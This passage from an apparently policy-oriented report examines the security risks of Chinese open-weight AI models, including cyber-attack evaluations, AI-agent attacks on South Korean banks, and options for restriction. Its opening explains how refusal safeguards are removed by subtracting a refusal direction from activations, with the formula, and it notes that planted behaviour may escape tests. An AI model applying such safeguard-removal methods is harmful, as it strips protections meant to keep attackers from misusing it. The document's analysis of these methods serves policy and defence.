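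In any case, an open model's safeguards last only as long as its user wants them to. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's tendency to refuse lies mostly along a single direction in its internal activity. To find it, they averaged the activity on harmful requests and subtracted the average on harmless ones. If **r** is that direction, scaled to length one, and **x** is the model's activity at some point in its calculation, then replacing **x** with

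**x** − (**x** · **r**) **r**

removes the part that leads to a refusal. The same edit can go permanently into the weights. It worked on all 13 models they tried, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama as well as Alibaba's Qwen. The House committee says that stripping a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute.

Baptista and Chen reported in August that Zhipu had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3, including screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse. But the screening and monitoring run alongside the model, so a hacker who downloads the weights can leave them out. Only the trained refusals come with the weights, and a hacker can remove those.

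### What the models can do for an attacker

If anyone can remove the safeguards, the danger depends on how capable the model is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real one should be harder to attack. On a separate set of 41 browser vulnerabilities, Kimi never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so on about 20.

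GLM-5.3 came out a month later and was much closer to the frontier. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos. Irregular found a bigger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

### The Korean bank attacks

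The best-documented case of criminals using these models began in late September, when someone broke into several South Korean banks. The attacks had exposed the data of at least 68,000 people by October 6 and were the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that a week later regulators counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed records.

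CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that searches for ways into a network by itself, and had run it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) adds that the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, an American model, in separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, an American programming tool.

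CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In one session, the attacker asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher in Guangdong province, but had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the identification tentative, and the details could be false. Nothing published links the attacks to the Chinese government.

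The attacks show that criminals can already use cheap Chinese models against real banks. They don't show that an American model would have refused, or that the attacker needed open weights, since anyone can also use DeepSeek's models through its online service. Weak defenses clearly helped the attacker. Regulators found security problems at 130 (23%) of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by October 8. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". He proposed letting banks use more AI in their defenses.

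The House committee calls South Korea an early warning. It also cites a September advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese developers of distillation, but the advisory doesn't say that running those developers' weights is dangerous. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies accuse Beijing only of probably knowing about the distillation, not of directing it. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. For buyers, the advisory is mainly a warning about supply, because the US government could sanction a developer it accuses of theft.

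### What limits could achieve

| Risk | If a company runs the weights itself | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaching China | Mostly disappears | Bar the Chinese-hosted service |
| Political slant | Remains, mostly in Chinese | Test the model on the subjects it will handle, and retrain it |
| Insecure code | Remains, as with any model | Check the code |
| Planted behavior | Remains, and tests may miss it | Keep the model out of critical systems |
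| Misuse by attackers | The company's own choice makes no difference | Repair vulnerable software faster |
| Losing later versions | The current version keeps working | Be ready to switch to another model |

A national ban on Chinese open-weight models would do less to prevent misuse than to address the other risks. If each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion weights takes up 4 bits, the whole model is 1.5 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Washington could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take the files down, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China. Hackers abroad could still download the models legally under US law or outside its reach, and criminals in the US who already break more serious laws are unlikely to be deterred.

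Law-abiding companies are easier to control, at least when they use large models. Kimi takes up 1.5 terabytes, and just holding it in memory requires eleven H200 chips, so most American companies run it on a cloud provider's chips. A rule for a few dozen cloud providers would cover much of the legitimate use of the biggest models. It would miss the small models that run on a laptop, which account for most downloads.

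#### Tracing derivatives

Rules for government contractors work only if somebody can tell what a product contains. By Alibaba's count, developers had built more than 170,000 models from Qwen by September 2025. When Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi. The public found out only because a user noticed "Kimi" in the model's technical name, and the company later admitted that it should have disclosed this.

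An inspector with access to the weights can do better, because further training usually changes them only slightly and a derivative still resembles the original model. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared one of Huawei's Pangu models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in parts of their weights, far higher than for other pairs of models. Huawei denied copying Qwen, so even this kind of evidence can be disputed. The method also doesn't work on distilled models.

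Disclosure rules would therefore depend mostly on companies telling the truth. Purchasing rules have an advantage over a general law because a government buyer can put the requirement in a contract and sue a supplier that lies. The government can also test before it buys. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement to evaluate AI at that stage with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing. Such tests would also help with American models, and unlike a list of banned developers, they wouldn't need updating each time a new Chinese developer appears. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven developers of strong Chinese models in June.

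#### Free speech

Courts have not decided whether publishing or downloading weights is speech. If it is, whether a restriction is constitutional would depend heavily on the government's reason for it. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to the American market, but the court relied on the app's collection of Americans' data. That reason doesn't apply to a model on someone's own computer. A ban based on a model's political slant would be harder to defend. In 1965 the court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver "communist political propaganda" from abroad.

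A second obstacle is that the Commerce Department's power to prohibit foreign adversaries' technology rests on an emergency powers law, which Congress amended to protect imports of "informational materials" such as books and films. Two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Lawyers would argue that model weights are informational too. Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law, but the constitutional question would remain. Purchasing rules raise fewer difficulties, because the government has wide freedom to choose what it buys.

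### Who would pay for restrictions

A startup that sends a model 50 billion tokens a month and gets 10 billion back would pay $200,000 at list prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro and $400,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. A ban would hurt startups less now than it would have in the summer, because many of them could switch to Amazon's Ergo. But they would have to retest their products, and a small company may have only a few engineers to do it.

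Researchers would lose more from a ban. Academics use Qwen for many experiments because it comes in a wide range of sizes, and repeating older results requires the same weights. People who look for backdoors and censorship in Chinese models also need copies. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. Any ban would need a broad exemption for research, including research outside universities.

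Security teams use these models too. Axios reported in August that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when American models refused. Zhipu has argued that small security teams shouldn't have to depend on a few closed developers. The argument is self-serving but has some force, since refusals meant to stop hackers can also block defenders. American labs could weaken it by giving more defenders access to their best models.

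### If Beijing restricts them first

American companies may lose access to new Chinese models whatever Washington decides. In July Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). It has the legal means to impose them because it already requires export licenses for a list of technologies. In August 2020, during the first dispute over TikTok, it added recommendation algorithms to that list, which gave it a say over any sale of the app.

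Beijing did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's strongest open model, in November, more than three months after those reports. Developers are already tightening license terms on their own. Kimi K2's 2025 license required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. Kimi K3 came with a custom license (TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), and the House committee says some new licenses make large users negotiate separate agreements.

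A Chinese restriction on releasing weights would keep the newest ones from hackers in every country, which an American ban can't do. It would not affect models already published, and attackers could still try to use the developers' online services. It would also be expensive for China, because its labs rely on American cloud companies to serve many of their foreign users.
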